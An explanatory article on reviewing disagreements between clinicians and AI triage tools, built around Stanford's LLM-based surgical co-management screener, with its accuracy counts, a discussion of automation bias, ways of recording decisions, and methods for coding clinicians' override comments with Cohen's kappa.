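# Reviewing disagreements between clinicians and AI triage tools to find the causes of errors

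## What happens when a clinician checks an AI triage recommendation

Triage is sorting patients by how urgently they need care or by whether they need a particular service. Nurses do it by telephone and in emergency departments. Hospital physicians do it too, for instance when they go through the next day's operating list to decide which patients a medical team should follow. A triage tool is software that does this sorting. Often it only makes recommendations, which a clinician accepts or rejects. A disagreement is a case where the clinician's recorded decision differs from the recommendation. A hospital that records disagreements can review them to find what went wrong in the software, the rules behind it, the hospital's routines or the clinician's decision.

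In telephone triage, a simple form of the task, a nurse reads a brief note of the caller's complaint and chooses between an ambulance, the emergency department, an appointment and self-care at home. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a tool for this using a large language model (LLM). LLMs that were asked to make the choice directly sent too many callers to a higher level of care than they needed, with over-triage rates of up to 0.50 on one subset of cases. The tool instead picks the relevant guideline from the set that telehealth nurses already use and works through its questions, and its over-triage rate was at most 0.02. This design separates the clinical rule from the reading of the note, and an auditor has to examine them separately too, because either can be at fault.

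Inside a hospital, a triage tool usually draws on the electronic health record (EHR). The US government's guide *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* describes an EHR as a digital version of the patient's paper chart, with diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and physicians' notes collected over time. Some of this material is structured data in fixed fields, such as the date of an operation, which a simple program can filter on. Much of the rest is free text, where a past stroke may appear only in the middle of a paragraph. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated into their EHR in 2024, a category that covers any software that classifies patients or gives them a risk score.

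### Recommendation, decision and outcome

When a clinician checks an AI triage recommendation, the process leaves three separate records. The first is the tool's output, with any explanation the software gives. The second is the clinician's decision. The third is what then happens to the patient, such as a consultation, a complication or an uneventful discharge. Staff record this in the chart over the next days, mostly in notes and orders written without the tool in mind.

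Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, built this separation into MedLog, their proposed standard for recording each use of an AI model in medicine. Each record has nine fields, including separate ones for outputs, user feedback and outcomes. The system writes the first entries when the model runs and gives the record an identifier. Later messages carry the same identifier, so feedback and outcomes can be added when they become available. Noori and colleagues caution that the link between a recommendation and an outcome is often indirect and delayed, and MedLog lets a hospital note how strong each link is.

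*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, the platform that connects LLMs to Stanford Health Care's patient records, and seven automations that run on it, each a fixed combination of instructions and data that performs one task. For the automation that screens surgical patients, 77.9% of clinicians' feedback was positive, meaning that the clinician agreed the patient might be suitable for a consultation. The consultation service saw 50% of the candidates whom clinicians confirmed, so a clinician's agreement is poor evidence that the service saw the patient. For example, some patients go to intensive care after their operation, and the service does not consult there.

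### How SCM Navigator works

The surgical automation is SCM Navigator. SCM stands for surgical co-management, in which surgical teams share the care of medically complex patients with hospitalists, physicians who specialise in treating hospital inpatients. For example, the surgeon looks after a patient's new hip while the hospitalist manages their diabetes and heart failure. Stanford hired six hospitalists for this work in 2012, according to Stanford Health Care's *Hospitalist Care Extends into Surgical Specialties*.

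The benefit of co-management to patients is less certain than its spread might suggest. *The Role of Internal Medicine or Hospitalist Co-Management in Surgical Specialties*, a review from March 2026, covered 22 studies, most of them observational; 15 reported shorter hospital stays and 16 reported fewer complications. In an earlier meta-analysis of 14 studies, *Evaluation of Internal Medicine Physician or Multidisciplinary Team Comanagement of Surgical Patients*, Shaw, Pelecanos and Mudge (2020) found no association between the involvement of an internal medicine physician alone and better outcomes, but physician involvement within a multidisciplinary team was associated with shorter stays and fewer deaths in hospital. This uncertainty matters for an audit because someone has to judge whether a patient needed the service, which no blood test or scan can settle.

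Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026) describe the tool's design and publish its full instructions in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage*. In the 30 days before an elective operation, staff enter an anaesthesia pre-operative evaluation and a medication list in the EHR. The day before surgery, the tool sends both documents to the LLM, along with a fixed list of eligibility criteria, the written clinical rules for which patients to flag. The LLM must answer with one of three labels.

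The LLM labels patients "Affirmative" if they meet any one of ten criteria. Eight are a history of stroke or transient ischaemic attack, heart failure, coronary artery disease, diabetes, hypertension, dementia, inflammatory bowel disease, or serious heart rhythm disturbances. The other two are current treatment with a biologic drug and current drug treatment for cancer. "Maybe" is for patients who meet none of the ten but have, for instance, an active cancer, hypertension described in the notes as well controlled, or three or more other fairly serious conditions such as sleep apnoea or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Everyone else is "Negative". With each label, the LLM must supply a short summary of the patient's problems, a direct quotation from the note and the number of the criterion it used, so that a reviewer can see the stated basis for the label.

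The instructions also forbid the LLM from making inferences. If the chart does not directly support a criterion, the LLM must answer Negative and mention that the information may have been insufficient. An anaesthesia note with little detail will therefore tend to produce a Negative, even for a patient who is quite ill.

Some problems are visible in the criteria themselves. Hypertension alone is rated Affirmative, while well-controlled hypertension is rated Maybe, but only if the patient meets no Affirmative criterion. Read literally, no patient can satisfy the Maybe rule, because anyone with well-controlled hypertension has hypertension, so the LLM has to infer what the writers meant. Wang and colleagues also list chronic kidney disease and dialysis among the clinical criteria from which they built the tool, but neither appears in the published instructions. A tool that followed those instructions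 exactly would rate a dialysis patient with no other qualifying condition Negative.

A second LLM step then converts the free-text answer into two fixed fields, a classification and an explanation. If this conversion fails, the classification defaults to Maybe, so an occasional Maybe could come from a formatting error rather than clinical doubt. If the first answer mentions missing or ambiguous documentation, the explanation should start by urging the physician to review the patient manually.

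Eligibility depends on more than medical history. The co-management team consults only on the neurosurgery, orthopaedics and ear, nose and throat floors. Alongside the LLM, a separate screen excludes some cases based on structured scheduling data. This screen is only as accurate as its data, and an operation's entry in the schedule does not always match what later happens to the patient.

The hospitalist sees the next day's elective cases inside the EHR, each with its label and explanation, compares these with the chart, and answers Yes or No on a form asking whether the patient is appropriate for co-management. A physician who declines a flagged patient can add a free-text comment explaining why. The tool remains in use. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a Stanford page last updated in August 2026, lists co-management screening among the platform's seven automations, along with others that sort referrals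 and look for patients who may benefit from hospice care.

### The published counts

Over about six months the tool triaged 6,193 cases, and hospitalists gave a Yes or No for 1,077 of them.

| Tool's label | All cases | Cases with an answer | Physician: Yes | Physician: No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 | 272 | 163 |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 | 12 | 40 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 | 19 | 571 |
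| Total | 6,193 | 1,077 | 303 | 774 |

In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues count both Affirmative and Maybe as flags. This gives four groups: 284 patients whom the tool flagged and the physician accepted, 203 whom the tool flagged and the physician declined, 19 whom the physician wanted but the tool did not flag, and 571 whom neither selected. The 203 are apparent false positives and the 19 are apparent false negatives. They are only apparent because nobody has established at this stage whether the tool or the physician was wrong in each case.

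Four standard measures summarise such a table. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, defines each by the group of people it counts, which is what readers most often get wrong. All four need a reference standard, the judgement or test result against which the tool is scored. Trevethan prefers this term to the older "gold standard", which implies more certainty than many of them deserve. In the Stanford study, the reference standard is the answer the hospitalist gave after seeing the recommendation.

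| Measure | Patients it counts | Share it reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Those the physician wanted | Flagged by the tool | 284 / (284 + 19) | 0.94 |
| Specificity | Those the physician did not want | Not flagged | 571 / (571 + 203) | 0.74 |
| Positive predictive value | Those the tool flagged | Wanted by the physician | 284 / (284 + 203) | 0.58 |
| Negative predictive value | Those the tool did not flag | Not wanted | 571 / (571 + 19) | 0.97 |

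Sensitivity and positive predictive value share the same numerator, 284, and are easy to confuse. The sensitivity of 0.94 means that the tool flagged 94% of the patients the hospitalists wanted, not that a flag is 94% likely to be right. For a hospitalist looking at a flagged name, the relevant figure is the positive predictive value of 0.58, which means that physicians turned down roughly two in every five flags.

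The predictive values also depend on the mix of patients. Hospitalists wanted 28% of the patients for whom they gave an answer. If the tool kept the same sensitivity and specificity on a list where they wanted only 10%, then among 1,000 patients it would correctly flag about 94 of the 100 they wanted and wrongly flag about 236 of the other 900. The positive predictive value would fall to 0.28. A hospital that compares its own figures with Stanford's should first check what proportion of patients its hospitalists wanted.

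Other published figures for the same tool come from different ways of counting. Wang and colleagues also refer to 163 false positives, which counts only the Affirmative flags. Excluding the Maybe cases altogether gives a specificity of 571 / (571 + 163), or 0.78, the figure in their discussion. In their abstract, they report that 23% of cases were recommended for consultation, but this is also the Affirmative share; the 1,582 flagged cases make up 26% of the total. Pandya, Liang and colleagues, in *Creation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Screen Surgical Patients*, call the tool the Surgical Screening Tool and report almost identical accuracy on 6,221 cases.

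Physicians accepted 63% of Affirmative flags and 23% of Maybe flags, so an audit that merged the two would hide a useful distinction. They responded to 30% of Affirmative cases but only 13% of Negative ones. The four measures describe only the cases they answered, and estimating rates for all 6,193 cases would require correcting for this imbalance.

### Results before deployment

Before the tool went live, Wang and colleagues tested it on 232 past cases. Physicians reviewed the charts and decided by consensus which patients were eligible, and the researchers scored several candidate LLMs against those labels. They chose o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, which had an accuracy of 0.96, meaning that its answers matched the labels in 96% of all cases.

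They scored the hospital's routine triage the same way, using the decisions physicians had made about these patients in their ordinary work. Its accuracy was 0.75. Its sensitivity was 0.55, meaning it missed almost half of the patients whom the consensus later judged eligible.

The tool's score of 0.96 is probably higher than it would be on new cases, because the developers refined their prompts on the same 232 cases and so partly fitted the prompts to that set. In deployment, the tool and the physicians agreed in 855 of 1,077 cases, or 79%. The drop from 96% to 79% doesn't measure how much worse the tool became, because both the patients and the standard of comparison changed. The development score compares the tool with a careful consensus, while the deployment score compares it with one busy physician's answer.

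Even a tool that reproduced the consensus label every time would have disagreed with the physicians' routine decisions in a quarter of the 232 development cases. The disagreement rate in deployment was 21%. A rate of that size is equally compatible with a poor tool, with a good tool and inconsistent physicians, and with sound judgement on both sides but incomplete eligibility criteria. The rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. By reviewing the 222 individual disagreements, 203 apparent false positives and 19 apparent false negatives, a hospital might be able to tell them apart and learn about the tool, the criteria, its own processes and its physicians.

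## Recording the clinician's decision before and after the recommendation

The 222 disagreements at Stanford are those that remained after the hospitalists saw the tool's label and explanation. If a hospitalist first thought a patient needed co-management, then read "Negative" and dropped the idea, the case counts as an agreement. Wang and colleagues collected one answer per case, so nobody can tell how often this happened.

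Even a few such cases would change the results. Suppose that, without seeing the label, the hospitalists would have selected 30 of the 571 patients whom both they and the tool passed over. The apparent false negatives would rise from 19 to 49, and sensitivity would fall from 0.94 to 284 / (284 + 49), or 0.85. The clinician and the tool can also miss the same patient independently. Stanford's physicians missed almost half of the eligible patients when they worked without the tool, so a clinician's No that agrees with the tool's Negative label is weak evidence that the patient did not need the service.

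### Automation bias and anchoring

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. Anchoring is the tendency for a person's later judgements to stay close to the first piece of information they see. It does not depend on trust in machines, since a colleague's opinion or an old diagnosis in the chart can also anchor a physician. Both biases make clinicians agree with a tool more often than their own reading of the chart would justify.

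The effect can be large. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of wrong advice from an LLM, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of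 the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Other studies found less influence. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy. But without AI they put the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of physicians who received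 a chatbot's assessment were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. The strength of the bias evidently depends on the task and the setting, so a hospital has to measure it among its own clinicians.

### Four ways to record the decision

SCM Navigator records the hospitalist's decision after they have seen the output. This design requires the least effort because it adds only one short answer to work the clinician is already doing. It detects cases where a clinician is confident enough to override the tool.

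In the before-and-after design, the clinician reads the chart, saves a first answer, sees the AI's recommendation and then keeps or revises the answer. This records disagreements that disappear once the clinician sees the recommendation. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's prediction. Final accuracy did not differ measurably, but seeing the prediction first generally raised the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. The rise was 19 percentage points among those who saw LLM explanations.

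In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with an LLM as either first or second opinion. Scores were similar, at 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the clinician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In surgical triage the added time would be greater, because the hospitalist would have to read every chart before seeing any label, losing the time that the tool should save. Recording both decisions for only a random sample of cases is more practical. Sampling one case in ten would have given Stanford about 620 before-and-after records in six months.

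Everett and colleagues also found that the LLM can anchor on the clinician's answer. When the LLM received that answer along with the case, its diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital should therefore keep the clinician's first answer out of anything the tool reads. The software should also hide the tool's output until the clinician has saved an answer. Six of the 70 participants in the study did not follow the procedure, all of them in the group where clinicians were supposed to answer first.

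Running an AI tool silently prevents its recommendations from biasing the clinician. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for silent trials in pathology, defines a silent trial as one in which a fixed version of an AI system runs on live clinical data, but clinicians cannot see its predictions and the predictions do not affect care. Many hospitals call this shadow mode. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in the UK's National Health Service that used shadow mode partly to rule out automation bias.

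*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) also recommends silent running for testing the data feeds, because it can reveal delays, missing data and patients whom the tool never processes. Silent running can continue after the tool goes live. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, kept its tool silent for a comparison group of clinicians and logged the alerts they would have seen. But the clinics discovered that slow systems were delaying the tool's feedback only by watching clinicians use the live version. A silent trial can't show how clinicians react to a tool, and it compares the tool with routine decisions that may be poor. The hospital must also decide beforehand whether anyone will act if the hidden output points to a patient in danger.

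The remaining design adds a second clinician, who judges the case without seeing the tool's output or the first clinician's answer. This can reveal cases where the first clinician and the tool agreed on a wrong answer, and it shows how often clinicians disagree with each other. However, it takes another physician's time, and a disagreement between the two clinicians does not establish which of them was right. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second opinion when the AI's suggestion substantially changes the clinician's first assessment. A hospital can do this only if it has recorded that assessment.

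| Design | Disagreements it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after seeing the output | Cases in which the clinician overrides the tool | First opinions that the clinician dropped; errors that clinician and tool share | One short answer per case |
| Answer first, then revise | Initial differences and changes of mind | Errors that clinician and tool share from the start | A full chart reading before the output appears |
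| Silent running | Differences between the tool and routine practice | Reactions to the tool; errors that clinician and tool share | No benefit to patients during the trial |
| Independent second clinician | Wrong agreements; differences between clinicians | Errors that everyone shares | A second physician's time |

### A worked example from ear disease

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, recorded clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI's predictions. Three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents each examined the same 100 images of eardrums. Their main task was to choose between chronic otitis media (here, a perforated eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the images again in a new random order, with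 the AI's predictions on the screen. The reference standard was the diagnosis two otologists agreed on, which the AI matched on 95 of the 100 images.

| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 787 | 46 |
| Incorrect | 384 | 83 |

The first diagnosis differed from the AI's prediction in 499 assessments, or 38%. Clinicians then accepted the AI's prediction in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33. If Yi and colleagues had recorded only the second answers, the 395 acceptances would have looked as if the clinicians had agreed with the AI from the start.

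With AI support, clinicians corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had also predicted the correct diagnosis, and Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the clinicians' own variability over the three months. Automation bias can explain at most the other 13, in which the AI was wrong.

Clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis after a wrong prediction only 13 times, mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. The published counts imply that they kept a correct diagnosis despite a wrong prediction 28 to 33 times, so they abandoned it in 13 of 41 to 46 such cases, or about 30%. When the AI agreed with a correct first diagnosis, they abandoned it only about 4% of the time. This difference suggests that the AI did mislead them, but it rests on just five images, which may have been hard ones on which readers would have wavered anyway.

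The result also varied with experience. Professors accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time when it differed from their first diagnosis, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. Junior residents who rejected the AI's answer were right in 8 of 48 assessments, while professors who rejected it were right in 11 of 26. An auditor should therefore not give every rejection the same weight.

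Everyone in the study worked without AI first and with it three months later, so learning in between may account for some of the improvement. A hospital would normally avoid this gap by collecting both answers in one sitting, but a clinician who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

### What to log for each case

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage by LLMs, advises linking each AI recommendation to the final human decision. A hospital needs a fuller record than this to study when and why clinicians change their minds.

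| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Tool version | The model, instructions, eligibility criteria and screen layout in use |
| Inputs seen | Which notes and data the tool read, and the version of each |
| Output | The label and explanation, or "no output" |
| Time | When the tool ran, when the output appeared and when the clinician gave each answer |
| Clinician's role | Specialty, seniority and usual service |
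| First decision | The answer before the output appeared |
| Final decision | The answer afterwards, even if unchanged |
| Confidence | A rating with each answer |
| Reason | A short explanation of the final decision |
| Chart opened | Which notes the clinician opened before each answer |

The screen layout belongs in the log because it can change how clinicians respond to the same recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Those who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. If a hospital added such a rating halfway through an audit, clinicians might agree with the tool more or less often even though the model was the same.

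The record needs a separate value for cases where the tool gives no output. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that reads stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart under exertion. The tool rejected 222 of 854 scans for poor image quality. It agreed with the cardiologists in 60% of all cases, but in 82% of the 625 cases where both gave a definite answer. Without a record of the rejected scans, an auditor could report only the 82% figure.

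Knowing how confident clinicians were in their first decision helps to interpret a change of mind. It is sensible to give up a guess, but a clinician who gives up a near-certain diagnosis may be deferring too much. The cardiologists surveyed by Mahdavi and colleagues said they would need to be 65% to 69% sure of their own diagnosis to disregard contradictory AI advice. Xu and colleagues collected a confidence rating with each answer, as did *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs.

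The EHR's access records can show whether the clinician opened the chart, so the form needs no question about it. If a hospitalist answers within seconds without opening the anaesthesia note, the answer is probably based on the tool's summary and should not count as an independent check.

### Designing the decision form

SCM Navigator has three labels, but its form has only Yes and No, so a hospitalist who agrees that a Maybe patient is borderline cannot record that. Of the 203 apparent false positives, 40 are Maybe cases that a hospitalist marked No, and in some of these the hospitalist may have agreed that the patient was borderline. A graded scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" would separate these cases from firm disagreements, and the hospital could still convert the answers to Yes or No to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

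Wang and colleagues define a Yes answer as "anticipate co-managing", which combines a judgement about the patient with a forecast of what the service will do. A clinician may well answer No for a very sick patient who is going to intensive care. Asking separately whether the patient has a medical need for co-management and whether the service can provide it would prevent this confusion.

Replies were optional, and hospitalists gave them for 17% of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiastic physicians may have given a disproportionate share of the replies, and they found that many who left no feedback still used the tool as a first screen. Requiring a reply for every case would fill the gaps, but a hurried clinician may click whatever closes the form, and the label on the screen suggests an easy answer. A reasonable compromise is to require replies for a small random sample of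 cases and leave the rest optional.

Accidental clicks matter most where disagreement is rare. Chart review suggested that three of the 19 apparent false negatives were probably accidental clicks. Those three are only 0.5% of the 590 answers to Negative labels, but 16% of the apparent false negatives. It is better to show the clinician the chosen answer for every case, allow corrections, and keep both versions in the log than to ask for confirmation only when the clinician contradicts the tool. Asking only then would catch some accidental clicks, but it would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

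As Wang and colleagues describe the form, answering No opens an optional comment box, whichever label the tool gave. The form therefore prompts a hospitalist who agrees with a Negative, but not one who answers Yes to a Negative and may have caught a patient the tool missed. The box should appear when the hospitalist disagrees with the tool's label. The hospital should also ask for reasons in a sample of agreements. For example, a hospitalist might accept an Affirmative because the patient has diabetes, when the tool gave that label because it misread a relative's stroke as the patient's own. The label would be right, but the same misreading could wrongly flag another patient.

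## Collecting and coding free-text reasons for disagreement

The practice of reading clinicians' comments to find faults in software began with rule-based alerts. These warnings appear in the EHR when a patient's data meet programmed conditions, such as a low potassium level in someone taking the heart drug digoxin. A clinician who overrides an alert can often type a reason. Hospitals kept these comments for audit but seldom used them to improve the alerts.

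At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reviewing alert overrides noticed some angry comments, and several of the alerts behind them turned out to be faulty. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then checked the alerts systematically. Over 22 months, 282 rules had triggered at least one alert, and 120 of those rules had at least ten comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer compared up to 50 randomly chosen comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer classed a rule as broken if even one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic, and as improvable if it worked as written but did not account for something clinically important in the chart. A second reviewer checked every classification.

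Sixty-two rules were broken and 13 were improvable, together 26.6% of all active rules. This is a minimum, because nobody investigated the rules with fewer than ten comments. A single misfire was enough for a rule to count, so the figure doesn't measure the share of alerts that were wrong.

One of the broken rules, the digoxin alert, fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled sample) where the rule required a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Monitoring alert counts can easily miss a fault that has been there since the rule was written, because the count never jumps.

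Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing which rules to investigate first.

| Rules ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation suggesting frustration | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier marked as worth investigating | 17 | 0.738 |

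The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A random order would put 12 or 13 faulty rules in the top 20. The wording of comments therefore helped to identify faulty rules, but their frequency did not. The classifier did only slightly better than the word list, and a person had to label about 1,200 comments to train it. Because comments averaged only 25 characters, the hospital chose to have staff read all of them every day, with those that expressed frustration highlighted.

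*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes the same practice at two large US health systems, where clinicians left 623,270 override comments over a period reported as 30 months, although the paper's dates span 41. In one of its four case studies, an alert warned anaesthesiologists that a patient having coronary bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker. A clinician commented that the patient had received one. The patient had taken carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's drug list. After the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

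### Getting comments worth coding

Many comments contain nothing about the tool. Rubins and colleagues sorted a sample of 200 pieces of feedback and found that 22% gave a clinical exception for that patient and another 10% accepted the alert or supplied the requested information. Some clinicians typed their passwords into the box, and others typed instructions for colleagues that nobody would pass on, such as a request to discuss an implant with the patient. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 68% of free-text entries in two Saudi hospitals were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". A label beside the box should state who reads the comments and what they are for.

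A menu of fixed reasons is quicker to use than a text box, but it can hide disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure treatment in chronic kidney disease. Clinicians could select from a menu that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose, but "other" was the only option available if they thought the recommendation was wrong. In 98 free-text comments, clinicians objected to the recommendation, and also wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that another physician was responsible. If a hospital uses a short menu with a text box, it can count the listed reasons quickly and also learn about reasons it did not expect.

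Ratings are a poor substitute for explanations. Both health systems in the study by Rubins and colleagues let users click a smiling, neutral or frowning face, but the teams could not use a frown that came without an explanation.

The team at Mass General Brigham spends about an hour each working day reading override comments and up to half an hour more on closer clinical review. Stanford's 203 apparent false positives over about six months would produce at most eight comments a week, few enough for one person to read.

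### The coding procedure

Coding means attaching a short label, or code, to each comment so that an auditor can count the comments that give the same reason. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Two people read a few dozen comments and draft the codes, each with a definition, an example and a note of what it excludes.
2. Both code the same sample separately, without seeing each other's answers.
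3. They measure how well they agree and discuss every comment they coded differently.
4. They rewrite the unclear definitions and test them on a fresh sample.
5. Once agreement is good enough, they divide the remaining comments between them.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on physicians' comments about LLM-written chart summaries at UC San Diego Health. Two reviewers coded the comments on 147 summaries with their own labels. They then merged their labels into 11 codes and each coded all the comments again. Missing information came up 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. Some physicians rated a summary as positive but still criticised it in their comment, so comments from clinicians who agree with a tool can also reveal its faults.

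Codes can be prespecified or emerging. An auditor fixes prespecified codes before reading the comments, which allows comparison between months or hospitals, but unexpected reasons all end up under "other". Emerging codes come from the comments and capture unexpected reasons, but whenever a coder adds one, someone has to recheck the comments already coded. Many audits will benefit from both. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* reports a pilot of another chart-summary tool in which the team fixed three broad categories and let 44 narrower codes emerge within them.

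In their methods section, Wang and colleagues describe their coding categories for SCM Navigator as prespecified, but in a figure caption they say they derived the categories by reading the comments. They don't report a second coder or a measure of agreement between coders. Another hospital that wanted to use the categories would have to write and test its own definitions.

Some comments fit two codes. Suppose a hospitalist writes "only HTN, and going to ICU anyway". The first half means that the patient is not complex enough, and the second means that the co-management team doesn't work where the patient is going. The coder can split the comment into two segments, as Kahl and colleagues did, or give it both codes. Either way, the counts will add up to more than the number of comments, and the auditor should say so. If the audit allows only one code per comment, the definitions need a rule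 for which code takes precedence. A sensible rule is to choose the operational reason (here, going to the ICU), because it would have ruled the patient out however ill they were.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The percentage of comments that two coders label identically overstates how well the codes work, because the coders would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula as

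kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort 50 comments into clinical reasons (the patient doesn't need the service) and operational reasons (the service can't see the patient).

| | Coder B: clinical | Coder B: operational | Total |
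|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: clinical | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Coder A: operational | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 23 + 18 = 41 of the 50 comments, so the observed agreement, Po, is 41/50 = 0.82. Coder A chose "clinical" for 60% of comments and coder B for 50%, so by chance they would both choose "clinical" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of comments and "operational" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

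Coder A chose "clinical" for seven comments that coder B coded as "operational", while the reverse happened only twice. Given this imbalance, the coders probably draw the line between the two codes in different places, and a clearer definition might fix most of the disagreement.

Kappa falls when one code dominates. If coder A had called 44 of the 50 comments clinical and coder B 43, and they had still agreed on 41, chance agreement would be 0.77 and kappa only 0.20. An auditor should therefore publish the table with the kappa. The usual verbal labels for kappa help little because they vary between guides. Kahl and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.64 and called it substantial, whereas UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) labels 0.61 to 0.80 moderate.

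The kappa formula assumes one code per comment. If comments can have several codes, the simplest solution is to calculate a separate kappa for each code, treating it as present or absent in each comment. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* proposes a variant, fuzzy kappa, that handles such comments directly.

Coders can anchor on a suggested answer just as clinicians can. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of online posts about AI agents, warns that its figures measure assisted agreement because coders saw an LLM's labels before choosing their own. A hospital that uses an LLM to suggest codes should hide the suggestions until both coders have finished the test sample.

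### Why Stanford's hospitalists declined 203 flags

Wang and colleagues give counts for five reasons among the 203 apparent false positives.

| Coded reason | Cases | Share of 203 | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient complexity | 76 | 37% | The patient met some criteria, but the physician saw no need for co-management |
| Incompatible level of care | 30 | 15% | The patient was going somewhere the team doesn't consult, often intensive care |
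| Wrong primary service | 22 | 11% | The team doesn't work with the service in charge of the patient |
| Outside physician group | 11 | 5% | Another group's hospitalists look after the patient, but the record did not show it |
| Changed to outpatient | 10 | 5% | The operation became an outpatient procedure on the day of surgery |
| Not itemised | 54 | 27% | No reason given in the paper's text |

The five listed reasons account for 149 cases, leaving 54 unexplained. Comments were optional, so some of these hospitalists may have written nothing, while others may have given reasons that fitted no category. The gap is large enough to affect the conclusions. If all 54 hospitalists had thought their patients were not complex enough, that reason would account for 64% of the declined flags instead of 37%. If all 54 patients had been going to intensive care or another unsuitable unit, level of care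 would become the most common reason, with 84 cases. An audit should count "no comment" and "other" separately so that readers can tell how many cases fall into each group.

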